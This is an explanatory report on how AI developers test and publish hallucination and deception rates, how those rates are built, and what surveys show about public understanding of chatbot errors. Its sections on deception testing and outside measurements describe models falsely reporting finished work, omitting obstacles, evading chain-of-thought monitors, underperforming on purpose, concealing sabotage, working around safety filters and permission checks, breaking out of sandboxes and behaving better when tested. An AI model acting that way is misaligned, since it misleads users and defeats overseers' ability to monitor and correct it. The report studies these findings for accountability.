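Anthropic tests for two kinds of hallucination, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Factual hallucinations are false statements about the world, while input hallucinations concern material the model never received. Under the company's broad definition of honesty, a model should assert only what it believes, express suitable uncertainty, and avoid creating false impressions through framing or omission.

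By this definition, Mythos 5.1 improved in some ways and got worse in others. Anthropic found it less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more likely to assert a falsehood when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. Businesses that build on a model write such instructions, and their customers normally can't see them.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra devotes about one page to hallucination and lists only one test there, on conversations that users flagged. The chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is more than 25 pages long. The card lists two tests under deceptive interactions with users: "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool".

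The most widely used version of ChatGPT may be the one whose error rates are hardest to look up. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for people who use ChatGPT on the free plan, on the cheaper Go plan or without logging in. Plus and Pro customers get it only after they reach a message limit. The update made answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that it also raised factual error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures, though they stayed below those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart, without figures in the text, but the same document has tables with exact scores for health questions, including a fall from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100 on the hardest set.

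OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that its free product became less accurate within three weeks, which many developers would not have done. But readers have to estimate the size of the drop from the chart.

Google has published less about hallucination. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes model cards as providing "essential information" on its models, including known limitations and safety performance. Before Gemini 4 came out, Mashable asked Google why its Gemini cards had no hallucination data. A spokesperson replied that the company rigorously measures helpfulness, tone and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and that hallucination rates "have steadily fallen" as models improve. Helpfulness, tone and sycophancy are separate issues from hallucination, and readers could not use the cards to check the claim about falling rates.

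### How a hallucination rate is built

In the simplest kind of hallucination test, a developer asks the model questions with known answers and sorts the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by some total, and developers can choose among several totals.

Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers 900 and gets 300 wrong, while Model B answers 500 and gets 50 wrong.

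| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 33% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 9% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 60% | 45% |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than Model A by every method, but how much lower depends on the denominator. Its error rate is one-sixth of Model A's when measured over all questions, and about one-third when measured over only the questions each model answered. The third method counts only questions for which the model lacks the right answer. Model A answers three-quarters of these wrongly, while Model B declines to answer nearly all of them.

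Model A also gets more answers right. A company could truthfully advertise it as more accurate, while a competitor advertised Model B as hallucinating less. A model that refused every question would never hallucinate but would be useless, so a hallucination rate means little without the share of correct answers.

Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Give each correct answer one point and each abstention zero, and subtract *c* points for each wrong answer. The scores are then:

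Model A: 600 − 300*c*

Model B: 450 − 50*c*

The two models are equal when *c* is 0.6, because Model A gives 150 more correct answers than Model B and 250 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does less than 60% as much harm as a correct answer does good, Model A is the better choice. That may be true for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz. For a nurse checking a dose, a wrong answer does far more harm than a correct one does good, so Model B is better by a wide margin.

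This trade-off appears in published system cards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. On Anthropic's net score, which combines correct and incorrect answers, Mythos 5.1 came slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and ahead of every other Claude model. A user who values caution could still prefer Mythos 5. In an early example, the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. However, o3 also answered more of those questions correctly than o1 did.

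### Why two cards' rates may not be comparable

Developers may report errors per claim or per response, and the two rates can differ widely. Aigazine, a news site, summarised OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025. It reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be correct because a response usually makes several claims. If a response makes seven independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%. A developer that published only the rate per claim would therefore appear about seven times as reliable as an equally reliable developer that published only the rate per response.

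The unit also affects how large an improvement looks. Compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the newer model made 47% fewer errors per claim but had 34% fewer responses with a major error. Compared with the older GPT-5 Thinking, which had done better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reductions were 27% and 21%. A headline about a percentage drop in hallucinations therefore needs to include both the unit and the baseline.

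OpenAI used an AI model with web access to check the GPT-5.2 answers. This is a practical way to mark thousands of responses, but graders also make mistakes, and these can dominate the result when real errors are rare. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and the grader catches them all but also rejects 1% of the correct claims, the measured error rate will be about 1.8%. Two companies with equally accurate models could publish quite different rates because one has a stricter grader.

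The choice of questions probably affects the hallucination rate more than anything else. A model may do well on national capitals and badly on the publications of minor academics, so a developer can get almost any rate by changing the mix. OpenAI's deliberately hard test on flagged conversations has the advantage of using mistakes that bothered real people, but it favours new models over old ones. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, the newer one will fail 10% of a test made up only of the older one's mistakes, while the older one will fail nearly all of it, even though the two are equally reliable.

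OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. The attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI calls those models' lower scores "expected". The same caution applies to any hallucination test made from past failures.

A test run without web search measures what the model remembers and whether it admits what it doesn't. A model that can search can look up the answer, but it can also pick a bad page or misread a good one. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* notes that search improves ChatGPT's answers, but that a few working links don't make the conclusion correct. An error rate measured without search may therefore be too high for someone who has search switched on. It also leaves out the mistakes that person is most likely to see, such as a citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim.

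Many models also let customers choose how much computing a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Google describes this setting in Gemini 3.8 Flash as a way to balance quality, cost and speed. Fortune (2026) noted a disclaimer in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." A customer who uses a cheaper setting may not get that performance. Picking the best of several results also favours lucky ones. If five settings were equally good, one would still score highest by chance, and the published score would be a little too high.

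Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so helps their marketing. They complained that OpenAI's card does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations, citing its internal hallucination benchmark. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell whether a difference between two cards comes from the models or from the tests.

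Comparisons over time have similar problems, even within one company. In its section on harmful requests, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in previous cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. The company's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a test called "Blocker Deception" where the September card had "Coding Deception". OpenAI also updated some of the alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra nineteen days after release and added the new results in an appendix. The safest comparison is between models in the same table, where the questions and graders should at least be the same.

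### How developers test for deception

Coding tasks are convenient for testing deception because the tester can compare the model's account with a log of every command it ran. Suppose a tester asks a model to repair a payment program and run its checks, but the checks need a database password that the model doesn't have. If the model reports that all checks passed, the report is false. If it instead describes the repair accurately but doesn't mention the missing password, the user would probably assume the checks had run.

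The second failure is harder to score because every report leaves something out, so a tester has to decide which obstacles a reasonable user would want to know about. The GPT-6.2 card has a section called Blocker Deception and reports more omitted obstacles for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-6 Astra. According to Rai, poor reporting to users was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 despite its decline from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI will evidently accept some decline, but knowing only that a result got worse doesn't show how much it will accept.

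The rate of dishonest code summaries fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5, which is enough to matter in practice, although Sonnet 4.6 was an older and cheaper model. A rate of 4.6% is still a concern for someone who delegates a lot of work. If it applied to every task independently, a programmer who assigned twenty tasks would have a 61% chance of getting at least one dishonest summary. Ordinary tasks may be easier than those in the test, which would make the real risk lower.

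Testers also look for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its answer. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning includes "I could not open the file" and the answer describes the file's contents, the tester has strong evidence of deception. Developers usually have a second AI model read the reasoning because there is too much for people to check.

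This method works only while models write down what they are doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. According to the overview of the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning text, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide something, and it found no sign of secret codes in the reasoning. Still, a falling rate of conflicts could mean either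 that a model deceives less or that it writes down less of what would reveal its deception.

MASK, the test xAI used for Grok 4, avoids the problem because it compares the model's answers with each other and ignores the reasoning behind them. But it tests whether a model lies when instructed to, not whether it covers up its own unfinished work. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, as Mythos 5.1 did.

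In staged scenarios, the tester makes deception easy or tempting. OpenAI's broken search tool is a simple example. Mowshowitz lists a section of the Fable 5.2 card called "Impossible Tasks", which directly follows one on reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the work). If a task has no legitimate solution, a model can only admit failure or fake success, so the tester knows in advance which report would be honest. Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit, which has sections on misleading users and on possible blind spots in the audit itself.

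Staged scenarios can cover rare and dangerous situations, but they are artificial, so developers also look at real work. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found cases of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered other misbehaviour as well as deception. OpenAI's own staff set the tasks, so the results may not carry over to a law office or a hospital.

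Published rates may also be too low, because models can recognise many tests and may behave better in them than in ordinary use. Fable 5.2's outputs mentioned a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

A low deception rate is good evidence that a model seldom deceives in the situations the developer tested, but weaker evidence about new tools, longer tasks or unusual instructions. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A high rate is often easier to interpret. Grok 4's result on MASK showed that the model would readily lie under pressure, though nobody could say how often customers would apply it.

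### Outside measurements

Independent testers can give many companies' models the same test, which solves most of the problems of comparing them. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It publishes a score for accuracy, a score for avoiding hallucination, and an index that balances the two. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy and on the combined index, but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

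Fable 5 is thus a real counterpart to Model A. The hallucination score measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer, which corresponds to the 75% and 9% in the example. Fable 5 answered more questions correctly than its competitors, but fourteen models were better at declining when they lacked the answer. Those rankings date from the summer and don't cover Fable 5.2. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 abstained even less than Mythos 5, which suggests that the company did not fix the weakness in its next version.

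These models do well overall on both the developer's net score and the independent index. But many competitors were more cautious, and a buyer who saw only Anthropic's comparison with earlier Claude models would not learn that. A card that compares a model mainly with its predecessors can be accurate and still leave out how the model compares with competitors, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

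The nearest outside measurement of deception is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of cheating by AI agents that the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It covers 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Cheating and deception overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent can take a forbidden shortcut and openly report it, or follow every rule and then exaggerate its results. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate of the five, but OpenAI's own tests show that it fails to mention obstacles more often than its predecessor. Both findings can be right, and a user who relied only on the tracker would miss the second.

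Fable 5.2's 4.1% is close to the 3.1% that Anthropic measured in its sandbox test for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since Anthropic used its own scenarios and counted only one kind of rule-breaking. Its test is more useful for comparing versions of Mythos. Mythos 5 broke out of the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, so Mythos 5.2 is a clear improvement by this measure.

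Small differences in the tracker deserve little weight. If all 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. On the same assumption, a model would have to cheat in at least 13 scenarios to reach Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9%.

The two Google results are the most useful for buyers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a September 2026 model, cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so buyers can't judge one of a company's models by another.

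Some outside testers have ties to the developers. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to test GPT-6 Astra's resistance to malicious instructions, and the model's system card also includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Such ties give testers access they would otherwise lack, but they are also a reason to prefer results that several groups have reproduced, especially when a tester ranks its own client first.

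### How often will a model invent a legal citation?

A lawyer considering GPT-6.2 Astra might want to know how often it will cite a case that does not exist. The launch post includes a legal benchmark that looks relevant, Harvey LAB-AA. The benchmark gives a model source documents and a detailed brief, and the model passes if its work is accurate and meets every requirement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 at about one-sixth of the cost, and that a version configured for lawyers did even better.

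That result is relevant to choosing a product, but it doesn't answer the question. Doubling a pass rate from 10% to 20% would leave about 80% of assignments failing, while doubling it from 45% to 90% would leave about 10%. A model can also fail for many reasons other than inventing a case, such as missing a fact or ignoring part of the brief. Because the benchmark supplies the documents, it reveals less about what happens when a lawyer asks for precedents and the model relies on memory.

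The lawyer could next look at OpenAI's tests for hallucination. The test on flagged conversations measures errors in difficult conversations on many subjects, and OpenAI warns that its rates don't represent ordinary use. A model's average error rate across recipes, history and software is also a weak guide to its errors in legal citations, because a citation is an unusual kind of claim that has to be exactly right and is easy to imitate.

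Engadget reports that ChatGPT continued to cite nonexistent studies, with made-up quotations, after GPT-6 reached all its users in October 2026. OpenAI warns that the chatbot can invent quotes and sources. Neither the article nor the warning includes a rate for these errors.

A real source can also mislead if it has little bearing on the claim it is cited for. Anthropic had teams of specialists use Mythos 5.2 on research problems in biology and other fields, and its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, criticises the model for "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance". The legal equivalent is citing a real case that does not support the argument, an error that a quick search to confirm the case exists would not catch.

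To get a rate, the lawyer would have to run a test. It should use questions from the firm's own practice and the same product, search setting and reasoning setting that the firm uses daily. Someone should look up every citation in a legal database and count invented cases separately from real cases that don't support the point. The sample has to be fairly large, because even a low rate matters over a whole brief. If 1% of citations are invented, a brief with twelve citations has about an 11% chance of containing at least one invented case.

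Three hundred citations would be a sensible number to check. If a model invented 1% of its citations, the chance of finding no invented ones among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Twenty clean citations would prove very little, since a model that invented 5% of its citations would still have a 36% chance of producing that result.

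## How much do users know about hallucination and deception?

Users can know four things about hallucination: that chatbots make things up, why they do it, how often it happens with a particular model and task, and how to spot a false answer. Someone can easily know one of these without the others. A lawyer who tests a chatbot's citations knows that it can invent a case. Many people assume that ordinary users know much less, without distinguishing among these four kinds of knowledge.

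### Having heard of the problem

Most American adults know that AI can be wrong, though fewer know the word "hallucination". For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025, asking how much they agreed with eight statements about AI's errors.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
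|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| I have seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| I have heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up | 47% | 24% | 30% |
| I know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating | 40% | 23% | 38% |
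| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| AI connected to the internet will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |

Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, which could inflate the figures at the top of the table. But 68% also rejected the false statement about internet access, so a habit of agreeing can't explain most of the result.

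Two months earlier, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research had polled 2,301 US adults. Mishra (2026) analysed their public data in *How do people think AI works?* When asked what hallucination means, 51% correctly chose that the AI makes things up, 21% thought it creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. AI users did no better than non-users (49% and 52% correct, too small a gap to mean much).

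Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up is probably too pessimistic. Someone who doesn't know the technical meaning of "hallucination" could fail the question and still know that chatbots give wrong answers. The 74% in the October survey suggests that many people are in that position.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found much higher awareness in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. They ran an online survey with mostly open-ended questions between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025. Of the 187 participants who used language models, 82% knew the concept of hallucination. When asked whether they had experienced one, 68% said yes, 18% said no and 14% were unsure.

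These participants were not typical of the public. The researchers recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 94% lived in Germany or Switzerland. About four in five used language models at least weekly, and a third paid for a subscription. A larger sample doesn't correct for recruiting through a university and a professional network, though the researchers argue that the number and variety of participants make the results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds. Even in this group, some people apparently learned about hallucinations from the example in the survey. One had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it.

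*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), another large American survey, covers errors in less detail. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. It found that 96% had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. About one in five adults felt extremely or very confident using a chatbot, which is roughly two in five of the 49% who use chatbots.

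Pew's results on "AI literacy and confidence" cover how much men and women have heard about AI and how confident they feel using chatbots, but not whether they know that chatbots invent facts. A user could be confident because they know which answers to check, or because they have never noticed a wrong one.

### Understanding why it happens

A language model builds an answer by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, using patterns it learned in training. When it lacks a fact, such as a library's closing time, the same process can still produce a plausible answer.

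In the Searchlight survey, only 28% of adults said that a chatbot guesses the next words. The most popular answer, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users gave nearly the same answers as everyone else, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% the database.

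A database normally returns a real entry or nothing, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database has good reason to believe a precise date or a full citation, even though a model can easily invent these details. Mishra suspects that this misconception leads people to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare how much people with different beliefs about chatbots trust their answers. The correct answer has also become less clear-cut because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, though they still write the response themselves.

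Some people also misunderstand what prevents errors. Only half of the adults in Eom and colleagues' survey rejected the statement that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. A user who believes this may reword the question when an answer seems doubtful, instead of checking the answer against another source.

People also overestimate how well they understand the technology. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of 5,154 US adults surveyed between 5 July and 1 August 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. They then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose an answer. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

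Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey report, said use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't establish this, because people who already feel confident may be more likely to become daily users. It does show that daily use is a poor sign of knowledge. The statements covered AI in general, so someone with a low score may still know about hallucinations.

### Knowing how often it happens

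To decide which answers to check, users need to know how often their model gets their kind of question wrong. Pollsters mostly ask about trust and errors people have noticed, and neither is a good substitute for that error rate.

In a British YouGov survey, 17% of people who use AI for fact-finding said they had never noticed it being incorrect or making things up, compared with 11% of those who use it for facts every day. Daily users were also more likely to say they noticed errors very or fairly often (33%, compared with 23% of all fact-finding users).

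A daily user who has never noticed an error has probably missed some. Suppose someone asks one factual question a day and the chatbot gets 2% of them wrong. The chance of 100 days without an error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. At a 5% error rate, it falls to 0.6%. Some of the 11% may ask easy questions or have only recently started using AI, but others have probably received false answers and believed them.

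Heavy users of AI chatbots tend to trust them more. YouGov asked Britons to rate chatbots as a source of facts from 0 to 10. Overall, 14% gave a score of 6 or more, compared with 43% of those who use chatbots daily to find facts. Among everyone who uses chatbots to find facts, 21% of those who often noticed errors gave such a score, compared with 35% of those who noticed them rarely or never. Seeing errors may reduce trust, but people who trust a chatbot may also check it less and so find fewer errors.

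Two 2026 polls found that nearly the same share of American adults had little trust in information from AI, but the shares with high trust differed widely. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI to provide accurate information, and 47% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 45% said not much or not at all. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August, only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. The figures for high trust differ mainly because "a fair amount" is a much easier option to choose than "very confident".

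Neither poll shows whether people's trust is justified, because that depends on what people ask the model. In Ryser and colleagues' study, 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely when an error would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but how much an error matters doesn't affect how accurate the model is.

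Users can hardly be blamed for not knowing the rate, since developers seldom publish one that fits an ordinary task.

### Spotting a false answer

Many people are at least somewhat confident that they can recognise false information from a chatbot. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults between 7 and 31 May and found that 14% were very confident and 42% somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information and advice from AI tools or chatbots. Confidence was higher among people who use AI for health information at least monthly (69%) than among everyone else (51%).

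In June 2024, KFF had found that only 42% were confident in their own judgement. That question covered chatbot information in general, so the two polls don't prove that confidence has risen. Both polls also measure how people rate their own judgement, and that judgement may be poor.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the explanation's wording.

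The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. To compare it with people's estimates, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the correct answer had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | People reading its explanations | The model's internal confidence |
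|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2 | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |

People were only slightly better than chance at judging which answers to doubt. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide, but the wording of their answers conveyed little of it to readers.

A second measure, calibration error, shows how far confidence is from actual accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

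calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. For example, if people are 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% are correct, that group's error is 30 percentage points. For all three models, the error was much larger for people's estimates than for the model's internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

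In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were appropriately less confident when the explanations expressed uncertainty. But longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the paired comparison with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

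The researchers then kept only the responses where the model's wording matched its internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve. This suggests that developers could help users by having models express uncertainty, although the gain might not be the same in a live product.

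The models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Current models make fewer mistakes, so trusting them is more often justified. But a reader who doesn't know the subject still has little except the wording to judge an answer by, and newer models write at least as fluently.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a laboratory study in which 27 people judged 120 items while researchers recorded their brain signals. Participants got 84% right overall and recognised between 86% and 91% of hallucinations, depending on the type. Since these rates are all above the overall score, participants must have done worse on the accurate items, rejecting some that were true.

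The percentages from the two studies measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The laboratory task was also easier in one way, because the participants were looking for false content. Even 84% accuracy would produce many false alarms in daily use, where most statements are true. A reader who judged 100 statements that accurately, five of them false, would catch about four of the false ones but also wrongly suspect about 15 true ones. Few people would keep checking for long under those conditions.

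Most of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics. Others looked answers up on Google or relied on intuition. These accounts are probably too optimistic, because people can't report the errors they missed. Knowing the subject helps, but people often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know the answer. They can check elsewhere, but only 20% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

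### What people know about deception

There is little direct evidence on whether users know that models can deceive them. None of the eight statements in Eom and colleagues' survey concerns a model that misreports its own work. Elsewhere in the survey, about 42% of adults at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Someone who believes this has little reason to expect a chatbot to say it has done work that it hasn't. However, some respondents may have taken the statement to be about whether AI has a will of its own.

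*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of whether users recognise manipulative or deceptive chatbot behaviour. The researchers interviewed 34 people about 11 kinds of manipulative behaviour, drawn partly from reports of real incidents. For each kind, participants read two replies to the same message, one manipulative and one neutral, and said whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive.

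| Behaviour in the reply | Participants who recognised it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Favouring particular brands | 31 |
| Posing as a qualified professional | 29 |
| Needlessly long answers or extra questions | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Hiding where its training material came from | 15 |

Participants were good at noticing replies that broke an obvious rule, such as a chatbot claiming to be a licensed counsellor, but they often missed behaviour that resembled ordinary politeness. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming". Another participant spotted invented academic references because ChatGPT had given her false ones before. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at recognising manipulation.

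Ordinary users would probably recognise manipulation less often than the participants did. All the participants were aged 18 to 29, many studied or worked in computing, and all had used a language model at least five times in the previous month. They also saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, and a researcher asked them about manipulation. Ordinary users get neither of these cues. The overall recognition rate is uncertain because the paper gives both 82.9% and an average of 7.5 out of 11, which is 68%. The counts for individual behaviours are therefore more useful.

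Most of these behaviours also differ from the kind of deception developers test for. Flattery, for example, can be manipulative without contradicting the model's reasoning or information. Posing as a counsellor is a clearer case of deception, but participants found it easy to spot.

Researchers have begun to study deception more directly. *RogueAI* (2026) presents a game in which a person questions two chatbots and tries to work out which one has been told to deceive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had five conversations with an assistant told to argue for set positions, some of them wrong, and learned this only afterwards. Both use models told to mislead, so neither tests whether people notice when a model falsely reports, without any such instruction, that it has finished a job.

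That kind of deception may be the hardest for a user to detect. Even an experienced accountant can't tell from the sentence "all forty match" that the chatbot opened only twelve receipts. They would need to see the record of opened files or check some receipts themselves. Subject knowledge, the best protection against hallucination, is much less useful here.

### Who lacks which knowledge

The knowledge users lack is mostly practical. A majority of American adults already know that a confident answer can be wrong, so repeating the general warning would help them little, though it would help a minority more. In the Searchlight data, people without a college degree and those in blue-collar or service jobs were less likely to know what hallucination means. The warning also needs to reach people who never open a chatbot, since 60% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI summaries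 in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

Most people, including most regular users, do not understand why hallucinations happen. This is probably the least harmful gap in their knowledge, because a person can check a citation without knowing how a language model works.

Almost no one knows how often their own model makes errors on their own task. Even professionals such as the lawyer would have to run a test to find out. Whether people spot errors depends more on the subject than on the person. A nurse may catch a wrong dose and miss an invented legal case, while a lawyer may do the reverse. People are most at risk from errors when they use a chatbot for a subject they don't know or give it work they won't check.

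## Why does published documentation not reach the people who use the models?

According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, the new models leave known obstacles out of reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose a shop owner asks a bookkeeping app that runs on GPT-6.2 to match her invoices to her bank payments. The app fails to open two of the bank statements, doesn't mention this, and reports that everything balances. The finding would have given her a reason to check, but she has never dealt with OpenAI or heard of the card.

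A safety finding in a model's documentation may not reach users for four reasons. The documentation may be too technical for them, it is not part of the app they use, it may describe a different version or set-up of the model, and the app's maker may not pass the finding on. Researchers have studied the technical language and the missing test settings. There is much less evidence on whether users ever open the documentation or whether app makers tell them what it contains.

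### From the card to the user

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. Six thought its language and layout suited engineers better, and one said that even students of the field needed a "cheat sheet" for the terms. The card described a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative, so a 200-page system card is presumably harder to use.

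*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, includes a table of who reads each kind of document. It lists regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, and safety researchers as the main readers of model and system cards, and notes that investors and civil-society groups also use them. The table has no column for the people who use the finished product. It is a general analysis, not a survey of readers, but it suggests which readers companies have in mind.

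The card's location is another obstacle. OpenAI publishes its system cards on a separate website, which a customer of the bookkeeping app has no reason to visit. The BAIR Responsible AI Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, advises that transparency "must show up in the product experience", for example through citations and signs of how confident the model is. Neither this guidance nor the interviews by Crisan and colleagues show how many users open a card.

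Correct information can be of little help when it is published somewhere other than where people are looking. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, although correct information was available elsewhere on the site. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses the case in a review of research on how people respond to false answers from chatbots. A customer who misses the right page on an airline's website is unlikely to find a PDF on the website of the company that made the model.

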